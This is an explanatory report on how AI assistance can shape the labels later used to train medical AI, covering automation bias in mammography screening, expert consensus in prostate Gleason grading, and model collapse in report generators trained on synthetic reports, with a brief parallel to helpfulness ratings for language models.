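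The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no unaided reading, so some of these mistakes might have happened anyway. But a second mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, suggests that readers do copy mistakes from the AI. Its radiologists had a 72% chance of a wrong diagnosis when they consulted a wrong suggestion, and their errors tended to match the suggestion's in size and direction. Adam and colleagues found copied errors of this kind very hard to pick out of a training set. Neither experience nor explanations of the AI's output made a significant difference in this second experiment, although the radiologists often looked at the AI's heatmap before its suggestion.

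### When the AI marks nothing

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes by a commercial system from the company Lunit, whereas Dratsch and colleagues planted their errors. Ten readers from the British national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the AI, which marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The AI had correctly flagged 26 cases as cancer, correctly cleared 6, missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms.

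The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers the AI missed. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on its false alarms, so the wrong alarms seem to have made them more accurate. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when they read it without the AI. Only two did after the AI put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

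Both changes mean that the readers recalled fewer women for further tests. Everyone used the AI in the second reading, and no group read twice without it, so the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. But the drop was larger for the cancers that the AI missed (32 percentage points) than for its false alarms (18), which suggests that the missing marks had a separate effect.

The readers' eyes also moved differently. On the missed cancers they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. On the false alarms each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct suggestions did not change how the readers looked at the images. Taib and colleagues conclude that the readers searched less and so overlooked tumours. But these differences are only about 5%, which seems too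 small to explain why the readers missed almost half the cancers they had found alone. Some of them may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an experiment with 12 screening radiologists, found a similar shift of attention towards suspicious areas and away from the rest of the breast, but accuracy went up.

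An unmarked image influences a reader because she knows the software has scored every part of it and found nothing above the threshold. If an AI marks 90% of cancers and leaves 90% of healthy women unmarked, the absence of a mark divides the odds of cancer by nine. A radiologist who would have given a faint shadow a 50% chance of being cancer should now give it 10%, provided the AI's mistakes are unrelated to her own. This reasoning is sensible, but it will lead her to clear some of the women whose cancers the AI has missed.

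A false alarm is easier to correct than a miss because the reader has a particular spot to examine. To catch a miss, she has to search the whole image as if the AI had not been there. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found this imbalance in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a study in Strasbourg in which four radiologists reviewed mammograms already annotated by a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. The four radiologists removed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed.

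The Strasbourg study is also evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines. The odds that a reviewer overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague, mainly because reviewers rejected the AI's false alarms. They corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person. All of them had read a summary of the AI's common failures, which may have helped. But they rejected 63% of its false marks on large benign calcifications and only 21% of those on benign masses. They therefore tended to leave certain kinds of mistakes in place, whereas the corrector in the simulations by Adam and colleagues removed mistakes at random.

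Dropping every patient who had triggered an alarm, which worked well in those simulations, would not remove the missed cancers. A woman whose cancer the AI missed triggered no alarm, so she stays in the training set with the label "normal".

The study doesn't show that AI support makes readers miss a further 32% of cancers in ordinary screening. That figure comes from ten readers, 14 cancers and one company's software, and the readers had little experience of working with AI. Taib and colleagues also filled almost half of the test set with the AI's mistakes. Of the 20 cases that the AI cleared, 14 had cancer, whereas in ordinary screening only a handful of women in every thousand have it. Trusting an unmarked image was therefore usually wrong in the test, but would usually be right in a clinic. The laboratory setting may exaggerate the effect, since no patient's health depends on the answer,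 or understate it, since readers who rarely see the AI fail have less reason to stay alert.

### AI support in routine screening

The best evidence from ordinary screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The readers could see the score from the start, but the software hid its marks on the image until they chose to display them, which they were instructed to do at the end of each reading.

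*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results from two years of follow-up. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
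| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and almost no additional false alarms. Hernström and colleagues showed readers the AI's risk scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias", which would make readers less suspicious of low-scoring images and more suspicious of high-scoring ones. Readers were told to recall every woman in the AI's highest risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they still used their own judgement and recalled only 38.9% of them.

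Readers may have come to rely on the AI more during the trial. AI support increased detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers got used to the system and perhaps trusted it more as follow-up tests on recalled women confirmed cancers it had flagged. Readers get these confirmations within weeks, but may wait two years to learn that the AI was wrong about a woman they sent home.

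Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the clinician and the model should be evaluated together. This helps reconcile MASAI with the laboratory results, because AI support can make readers worse on the few cancers the AI misses and better on the many it finds. In routine screening, the gains can easily outweigh the losses.

### Fewer errors, more of them shared

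To see how this affects the labels, suppose that 1,000 women with cancer attend screening and the AI misses 100 of the cancers. Suppose also that readers perform on those 100 as they did in the eye-tracking study, and that the AI's marks improve their reading of the other 900 enough to bring overall sensitivity close to the MASAI figures.

| | Reading alone | Reading with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
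| Missed, of the 100 that the AI missed | 29 | 61 |
| Missed, of the 900 that the AI marked | 231 | 134 |
| All missed cancers | 260 | 195 |
| Share of these that the AI also missed | 11% | 31% |

With AI support, readers wrongly label a quarter fewer cancers as normal, but their errors are now strongly correlated with the AI's. Assisted readers miss 19.5% of all cancers, so if their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would miss about 20 of every 100 cancers the AI misses. They actually miss 61. As a result, they correct only 39 of the AI's 100 misses in the next training set, while unaided readers would have corrected 71.

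How much independent correction could be lost depends on whether people can detect cancers that the AI misses. Some tumours are hard for everyone. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* found 13 cancers that an AI failed to locate, and human readers had a median error rate of 62.6% on them. But *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studied 26 cancers on which Lunit's software and unaided radiologists had disagreed. Those that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that radiologists missed. The radiologists seem to have overlooked large abnormal areas, while the AI gave small tumours scores that were too low, sometimes just below the threshold.

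A screening programme can use these differences without showing readers the AI's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any image that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had flagged it.

MASAI's design could align readers' errors with the AI's in another way. A cancer with a low AI score had only one reader instead of two, so the AI's misses received less human attention even if the score influenced nobody. The trial's data could settle whether the remaining errors follow the AI's. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. If readers in the AI group missed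 more of the low-scoring cancers than readers in the control group, AI support made screening worse for women with those cancers, even though it improved screening on average.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

If a reader recalls a healthy woman, further tests usually correct the mistake soon afterwards. But if the reader clears a woman with cancer, nobody tests her, and she is recorded as "normal", like the untested patients whom Chang and colleagues studied. The label may stay wrong until she notices a lump and a pathologist finds cancer in a biopsy. Because the AI has no part in that diagnosis, the diagnosis provides an independent check on both the AI and the reader. The developer can then correct the old mammogram's label.

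The main outcome of MASAI was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

Interval cancers are a scarce source of corrected labels and are hard to interpret. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They could see signs of cancer that the original readers had potentially missed in 31% of the cases, and no signs in the other 69%. At these rates, a service that screened 10,000 women would find about 16 interval cancers in two years, of which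 about 5 would have been visible at screening. By then the developer might already have trained another model on the uncorrected labels.

Better models do not necessarily find more interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers. This could happen if the developer trained the system mostly on cancers that readers had already found, or if the remaining interval cancers left no trace on the earlier images.

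Some mistakes never show up as interval cancers. If a reader misses a slow-growing tumour and another reader finds it at the next screening, the programme records a success. Overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have harmed the woman, is even harder to detect. The biopsy correctly labels the tumour as cancer, but she has surgery she did not need. Once a surgeon has removed the tumour, nobody can find out whether it would have harmed her.

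MASAI's figures are consistent with some overdiagnosis. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, at or between screenings. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening and prevented at most 11 interval cancers, which leaves 65 unexplained. Chance may account for some of them. Others may match cancers still undetected in the control group that will be found at a later screening, in which case AI support found them early. The rest would be overdiagnosis. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 77% and halve its advantage over the control group.

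The types of tumour found give mixed evidence about whether the additional cancers were overdiagnosed. AI support did not increase detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the very early tumours most associated with overdiagnosis, and more than half of the additional ductal in situ cancers were high-grade. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers the additional cancers a benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, in which the AI group should have fewer cancers if the trial caught the additional ones early. If many of them were overdiagnosed, a model trained on these labels would learn to find more tumours of the same kind,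 and pathologists would correctly confirm each one as cancer.

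## Tumour grading, where expert opinion is the reference

A biopsy can reveal that a radiologist missed a cancer, but a pathologist still has to examine the tissue under a microscope and decide whether it contains cancer and, if so, how aggressive the cancer looks, which is its grade. No later test shows a tumour's true grade, and experienced pathologists often disagree about the same slide. Developers therefore usually measure an AI grader against the opinion of a panel of experts. Once those experts use AI themselves, their agreement with the AI grader is hard to interpret.

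### Grading a prostate tumour

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how the tumour's glands look, using the Gleason system. In a biopsy, the patterns run from 3, where the tumour still forms separate glands, to 5, where it forms almost none. The Gleason score adds the two most common patterns, with the more common one first, so a tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3+4. If a less common third pattern is higher, it replaces the second. Pathologists then convert the score into one of five grade groups: 3+3 is group 1, 3+4 is group 2, 4+3 is group 3, any total of 8 is group 4, and 9 or 10 is group 5.

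A tumour made up of patterns 3 and 4 belongs to group 2 if pattern 4 covers 45% of it and to group 3 if pattern 4 covers 55%. Two pathologists who see the same glands can therefore choose different groups if their estimates of the area differ slightly. The group helps determine whether the patient has surgery or radiotherapy, or only regular monitoring.

Researchers measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, κ = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if each grader gave out the same number of each grade as before but assigned them to cases at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The version most common in this field weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so confusing group 2 with group 4 counts four times as much as confusing group 2 with group 3.

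In *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading*, two specialists in urological pathology reached a kappa of 0.89 with each other on 425 biopsies, but only 0.50 to 0.59 with general pathologists. Larger groups of specialists also disagree. *Pathologist-Level Grading of Prostate Biopsies with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared 23 specialists on 87 biopsies and found that each one's average agreement with the others ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. The AI's average was 0.62, near the low end of the experts' range, but this doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

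### Training and scoring an AI grader

The largest test of AI graders so far is PANDA, a 2020 competition in which 1,010 teams trained algorithms on 10,616 prostate biopsies. In *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) report that the training labels came from routine pathology reports at a Dutch hospital and from a single specialist in Sweden. Panels of specialists set most of the grades for the final tests.

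The Dutch panel had three members, who first graded each biopsy alone. If two agreed and the third was only one grade group away, the panel used the majority grade. If they disagreed more than that, the member furthest from the others looked at the biopsy again, this time seeing the others' grades but not their names. The panel then met to discuss any biopsy still in dispute. So even without AI, a panel's grade can depend on one expert seeing what the others think.

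The panels nevertheless seem to measure something stable. When European and North American specialists graded each other's test biopsies, their majority votes agreed with the other side's reference at a kappa of about 0.94. The 15 algorithms that Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues selected for further testing had an average kappa with the reference of 0.86 on biopsies from American laboratories and 0.87 on new ones from Sweden. They agreed with the reference more closely than 13 general pathologists did on a Dutch sample (0.88 versus 0.77), and about as closely as 20 American general pathologists did on another sample. Because the panels' grades did not depend on the algorithms, these results are good evidence that the algorithms had learned to grade much as specialists do.

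Several of the leading teams also built a small feedback loop into their training. They treated disagreement between pathologists as noise and wrote software to find biopsies whose recorded grade differed sharply from the model's prediction. The software dropped or relabelled those biopsies, more aggressively as the model improved. This removes pathologists' slips, but also evidence of the model's consistent mistakes. The high scores against outside panels suggest that the cleaning did more good than harm. The teams could not have known this without those panels, because removing or changing the labels a model disagrees with always raises its agreement with the labels that remain.

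The American panel used immunohistochemistry, a staining method that makes certain proteins visible and can confirm a tumour, to help decide whether cancer was present. This supports the finding that the algorithms missed fewer cancers than the American pathologists did (1.9% against 7.3%). But the stain does not show a tumour's grade, so when the algorithms put many group 3 tumours in group 4, the only evidence of a mistake was that the panel had put them in group 3.

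### What a rise in agreement can show

Pathologists grade more like specialists when they have an AI's help. Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, asked 14 pathologists and trainees to grade 100 biopsies alone and then, at least three months later, with an AI's grade and a coloured map of the tumour. Their median agreement with the three-member Dutch panel rose from 0.80 to 0.87. On a further 87 biopsies, their median agreement with international experts who had graded the cases in 2015 rose from 0.73 to 0.79. Neither set of reference grades had changed to match the AI's, so the pathologists had come closer to expert opinion.

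The spread of the pathologists' scores also narrowed by about a third, according to the preprint by Bulten and colleagues. Of the ten who had scored below the AI when working alone, nine improved. None of the four who had scored above it improved, though their losses were tiny. An AI that is better than most of its users will raise the average in this way but add little to the judgement of the best ones, whom a developer would want on a panel.

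If the panel members also use the AI, its score can rise even though the AI hasn't changed. Suppose the AI always puts a certain kind of tumour in group 4, while an unaided expert chooses group 4 40% of the time and group 3 otherwise. If *p* is the chance that an expert chooses group 4, a majority of three will choose it with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With *p* at 40%, the panel agrees with the AI 35% of the time. If one in three of the experts who would have chosen group 3 switch to group 4 after seeing the AI's grade, *p* rises to 60% and the panel agrees with the AI 65% of the time, which almost doubles the AI's score. Majority voting magnifies this shared influence, even though it cancels mistakes that experts make separately.

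*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) inadvertently illustrates why it is difficult to establish whether this happens in hospitals. The study followed the introduction of a commercial system, Paige Prostate, at three English hospitals. In one phase, pathologists committed to a diagnosis before opening the AI's output. In a later phase, they could consult it from the start. In both phases, the study scored the AI's detection of cancer against the final diagnosis, which the pathologists had reached with the AI's help. At one hospital, the AI correctly cleared 59% of benign cases in the earlier phase and 90% in the later one.

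The mix of patients had probably changed by the later phase. The share with a benign diagnosis rose from 16% to 20%, and the share the AI flagged, which the pathologists could not have influenced, fell from 88% to 82%. If pathologists who saw the AI's flags first had accepted more of its false alarms as cancer, that would explain the jump, but the benign share should then have fallen. Browning and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to the small number of benign cases. They may be right, but they cannot check this with their reference.

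Their evidence on grades is more reassuring. Among 386 patients whose pathologists had committed to an assessment before seeing the AI's, the AI review led to 21 changed reports, 19 of them changes of grade. Twelve grades went up and seven went down, and only nine of the 19 new grades matched the AI's exactly. The distribution of grades did not differ significantly between the period before AI and the period of full use. Still, three of the eight pathologists who answered the final survey worried that the AI might influence their grading.

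Even a diagnosis made before the AI gives its answer may not be wholly independent of the AI. One pathologist in the study noticed a tiny suspicious area, leaned towards calling it benign and considered ordering a stain. Knowing that the AI would review the slide next, the pathologist applied a different threshold, recorded the case as benign and waited. The AI flagged the area, and further examination led to a diagnosis of cancer.

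### How far experts move

Researchers can tell a useful correction from a harmful one only if the task has an answer they can look up. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the percentage of cells in a tissue image that are tumour cells. Pathologists estimate this percentage by eye, as they do the areas of Gleason patterns, but researchers can check this estimate against a count of labelled cells. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The study used 25% as the minimum.

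The 28 pathology experts in the experiment, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage on 20 image patches. Two weeks later they did so again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half of the patches had a time limit of ten seconds each. With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

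The AI helped less with deciding whether an estimate fell above or below the 25% line. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the line. The switch corrected a wrong answer 29 times and overturned a correct one 38 times (7% of all consultations). That percentage would be higher if it counted only the cases in which the AI was wrong. AI assistance might therefore improve the labels for a developer who trained on the experts' percentages, but worsen them for one who recorded only "enough" or "too few".

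A standard measure of how far someone moves is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 20% of the cells are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 40%, and she records 30%. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5, where 0 would mean she ignored the AI and 1 would mean she copied it. Although she moved only halfway towards the AI's estimate, the figure she recorded is above the 25% threshold and the correct figure is below it.

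Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the AI's prediction influenced experts' final estimates on average. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts did not overturn correct answers more often when short of time, but when they did overturn them, their estimates were off by 28 points on average, compared with 19 when they were not short of time. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

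These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. No group read the patches twice without the AI, and an expert's second estimate, two weeks later, will differ somewhat from her first anyway. Both her second estimate and the AI's prediction tend to lie near the truth, so on average she will seem to move towards the AI even if she ignores it. Time pressure could increase this apparent shift by making first estimates less accurate. Some of the 38 overturned answers would probably also have changed without the AI, particularly on patches close to the 25% line.

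If the AI's estimate really does pull the pathologist's label about halfway towards it, and continues to do so, the error would shrink with each round of retraining. In the example, the AI was 20 points too high and the label 10. A successor trained only on such labels would be 10 points too high, its assisted labels 5, and so on towards zero. This happens because half of each label is still the pathologist's own judgement. The correction weakens if years of seeing the AI's estimates change what she would have written unaided. Someone could detect that change in tumour-cell estimates by counting the cells, but Gleason grades are checked against the opinions of her colleagues, whose judgement may have changed in the same way.

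### How regrading can look like progress

A shift in grading can also make patients appear to live longer. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with low-grade tumours, of whom 90 have a 2% risk of dying of the cancer and 10 have a 10% risk. Another 100 patients have high-grade tumours and a 20% risk. After seeing the grades from an AI that grades more severely, the pathologists move the 10 patients with a 10% risk into the high-grade group.

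| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-grade patients | 100 | 90 |
| Their average risk of death | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| High-grade patients | 100 | 110 |
| Their average risk of death | 20% | 19.1% |
| Average risk of all 200 | 11.4% | 11.4% |

The average risk falls in both groups, although no patient's risk has changed, because the 10 patients had the highest risk in the low-grade group and have the lowest risk in the high-grade group. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, described this effect in cancer patients. They named it after the comedian Will Rogers, who is supposed to have joked that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. New diagnostic technology had moved patients from "good" stages of the disease to "bad" ones, and survival improved in every stage. When Feinstein and colleagues grouped the patients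 by symptoms, which the technology could not alter, survival was about the same for patients from the earlier and later periods.

Gleason grading has shifted before, without AI. In *Improvements in Prostate Cancer Survival Rates May Be Result of Classification Change* (2005), researchers at the University of Connecticut Health Center argued that an apparent improvement in survival over a decade might reflect a change in how pathologists classified tumours. AI could cause another such shift, since the PANDA algorithms tended to give higher grades than general pathologists did. Browning and colleagues found no sign of one at their three hospitals.

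A hospital can guard against the illusion by looking at all its patients together, where the death rate stays at 11.4%. It can also check how well the grades rank patients by risk. In the example, the AUC for predicting death is 0.71 with both the old and the new grades, so the new ones are no more informative. But they aren't clearly wrong either, because the 10 patients have a risk between those of the two groups, and where to put them is partly a convention. A model trained on the new grades would learn the new convention, and a panel that had adopted it would judge the model's grades correct.

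### Consistency and survival

One argument for AI-assisted grading is that pathologists working without it disagree so much that a patient's treatment can depend on who grades the tumour. Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues argue that less variation would make the grade a better guide to prognosis. This is plausible, because random disagreement weakens the link between grade and outcome. AI assistance can also improve the quality of labels. In *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling* (Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist outlined internal bleeding on 57 CT scans, once from scratch and once by correcting an AI's outline. Another expert, who didn't know which was which, rated the corrected outlines 8.4 out of 9 and the manual ones 7.8. Correcting the AI's outlines took about a ninth as long as drawing them from scratch.

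Both arguments concern averages. An AI that grades one unusual type of tumour too low will do so every time, and pathologists who follow it will become more consistent but less accurate on that type. The CT experiment used a reviewer whom the AI had not influenced, so its result doesn't just reflect the AI's agreement with itself. The experiment could still miss a mistake that the reviewer also tended to make.

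A grade is meant to predict what the cancer will do, so it can be checked against survival, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the slide. Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, used AI-based grading to predict deaths from the disease. A review by Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, reports that a model built on AI measurements of Gleason patterns predicted such deaths better than the usual grade groups. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* replaces the Gleason groups with four new risk groups, which outperformed the existing five in data from 2,647 men with at least ten years of follow-up. All the men had had their prostates removed, which limits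 how far differences in treatment could explain differences in survival.

In other cases, treatment makes it hard to find out whether the patient needed it. In the study by Browning and colleagues, one man's grade went from group 2 to group 3 after the AI review. Because of the higher grade, he had surgery and was not offered monitoring, as he might have been in group 2. As with overdiagnosis in breast screening, nobody can now find out whether he needed the treatment.

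The choice of survival test also matters. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol, describes a planned check of whether death rates from prostate cancer rise with the AI grade. A grader could pass that check after an uninformative shift, as the regraded hospital would, with death rates of 2.0% in one group and 19.1% in the other. Ten years is also a long time to wait for results when developers may retrain every year. Newer tools still rely on opinion. The reference for *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* was the consensus of two specialists. Replacing them with a second AI would not solve the problem if it had learned from the same experts and shared the first one's mistakes.

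### Helpfulness as a grade

Developers who train a language model to be helpful are in much the same position as the developers of an AI grader. Raters compare answers, often disagree, and have their judgments combined by majority vote or averaging. If the raters consult an AI that favours a certain kind of answer, a modest influence on each rater can produce a large change in the majority verdict, as it did with the three pathologists. Raters' standards can also shift. If they start to call borderline answers unhelpful, the average answer in both the "helpful" and "unhelpful" groups may serve users better, although the model has not improved.

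Helpfulness is harder to check than a Gleason grade because it does not predict any single event. A developer can test code, but may never learn whether advice about a difficult decision was wise. A rater who changes her mind after reading an AI's comments may have noticed a real flaw or accepted a false one. Rosbach and colleagues could tell the equivalent cases apart by counting cells, but a helpfulness label is the same in both.

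## Medical report generators trained on their own reports

In the earlier cases, an AI produced a score, a mark or a grade, and a clinician wrote the record. Hospitals now also use generative AI to draft the record, including radiology reports, discharge summaries and replies to patients. This gives the AI influence over what the record mentions. If a doctor signs a draft that leaves out a rib fracture, the next model is trained on a report without the fracture, even though nobody judged that the bone was intact.

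He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens when no human text enters the loop after the first round. Within four generations, their models stopped mentioning some rare findings and described sick patients as healthy. Unlike this experiment, real hospitals keep old human-written records and have doctors who correct the drafts.

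### Four generations of synthetic text

The team first fine-tuned a general language model on real clinical text, which means they continued its training on this narrower set of examples. They used this "generation 0" model to generate a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and trained generation 1 on that dataset alone. They trained each later generation, up to generation 4, on text from the one before it. Every generation started from the same general model instead of from its predecessor, so any decline must have come through the text.

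The largest test used 216,307 chest X-ray reports and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The model's only input was a cue to start writing findings, with no image or patient details. By generation 4, its vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and 95% of its reports followed a narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample the team analysed. The remaining diagnoses were mainly the most common ones, such as pneumonia.

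The team also measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*).

A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. In a test on 790 notes from several specialties, perplexity on real text rose from 17 to 787. In a test on 5,000 radiology reports, the generation 4 model had a perplexity of 211.5 on real reports and 1.08 on its own. A hospital whose recent records were mostly AI-written could therefore test the model on those records and find that it predicted them almost perfectly.

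Vocabulary size is not a dependable warning sign either. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients, the vocabulary more than tripled. Many of the new words were unrelated to medicine, and terms for glaucoma subtypes became 78.5% rarer. The team had set the model to avoid repeating itself, which may have led it to use unusual words.

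### Real X-rays with synthetic reports

The experiment closest to a clinical label feedback loop used R2GenGPT, a system that generates reports from chest X-rays. Every generation was trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays, but the reports paired with them became synthetic, so only the labels deteriorated.

The generator deteriorated even though the X-rays were real. The share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, so almost ten thousand patients received fewer than a hundred different reports. Detection of pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, dropped from 83% to nearly zero. The rate of false reassurance, where a report declares no acute findings although the X-ray shows a critical condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the decline came from omissions. Each generation learned to repeat its predecessor's omissions, even when the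 fluid was clearly visible on the X-ray.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. The text gives the fall in a combined safety score as 70%, while a caption gives it as 55%, which matches the scores listed there (0.843 and 0.381). The share of X-rays that the first model labeled normal is 40.1% in one place and 60% in another. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, detection falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis, but in another the system reports the condition in 34.2% of images at first and 95.2% at the end. The last figure is hard to believe, because 95.2% of the final reports also described the X-ray as normal.

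The scoring method may explain the contradiction. The software scored detection by searching for keywords and checking the preceding 30 characters for a negation. In a stock phrase such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" comes 45 characters before the last word. If the team scored pneumothorax this way throughout, the software could have marked a standard normal report as showing a collapsed lung. The detection rates for individual conditions depend on this search, but the finding that the reports became nearly identical does not.

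Report generators can also repeat stock phrases without any feedback loop. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026), a study of systems that describe 3D CT scans, found that existing models had learned the style of a radiology report but often missed what was wrong with the patient. Most reports in its test set were normal, so a model could match much of the wording by writing a generic normal report. The tendency to repeat stock phrases probably made the X-ray system more prone to collapse, but it can't explain the whole decline, because almost all of the system's reports were different from one another at the start.

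### Why rare findings go first

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models trained on earlier models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made it widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and then, in successive generations, on its own continuations of them. Perplexity on the real articles was 34 for the model trained on real text and rose by 20 to 28 points over the later generations. Performance degraded only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

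Chance is one reason rare findings disappear from generated reports. If a finding appears in a fraction *q* of reports and the model writes *M* more, the probability that none of them mentions it is (1 − *q*)^*M*. For a finding that occurs once in 5,000 reports, a batch of 5,000 will omit it 37% of the time. If the next model is trained only on such a batch, it has no example of the finding to learn from.

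But chance can't explain the results on the 216,307 radiology reports. A finding that occurred once in 10,000 reports would turn up about 22 times in each generation, and masses and fractures are far more common than that. A more likely cause is the sampling method. At each step, He et al. restricted GPT-2 to the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities added up to at least 95%. Suppose that at some point in a report the model gives "no" a 98% chance and "displaced", the start of "displaced fracture", a 2% chance. "No" alone exceeds 95%, so the model never writes "displaced" there, and the next model's training data contains no fractures described that way.

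The X-ray system and the model trained on Wikipedia both used beam search, which looks for the most probable passage as a whole and so favours typical text even more strongly. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) retrained models over 13 rounds to compare beam search with a method closer to random sampling. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. The average number per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with the other method. Part of the collapse in the medical experiments may therefore come from settings that a developer could change.

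### Better accuracy with worse labels

Taori and Hashimoto were mainly interested in a slower kind of damage, which can continue while a model's accuracy improves. In their setting, the dataset grows in each round by *m* examples that people have labelled and *k* that the current model has labelled. Let *δ* be the largest amount by which a newly trained model exaggerates a bias in its training data. If *δ* does not grow as the dataset does, the total bias the loop adds can never exceed

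*δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

The limit is 5*δ* if the model produces 80% of new labels and 2*δ* if it produces 50%. The same reasoning could apply to AI-generated preferences.

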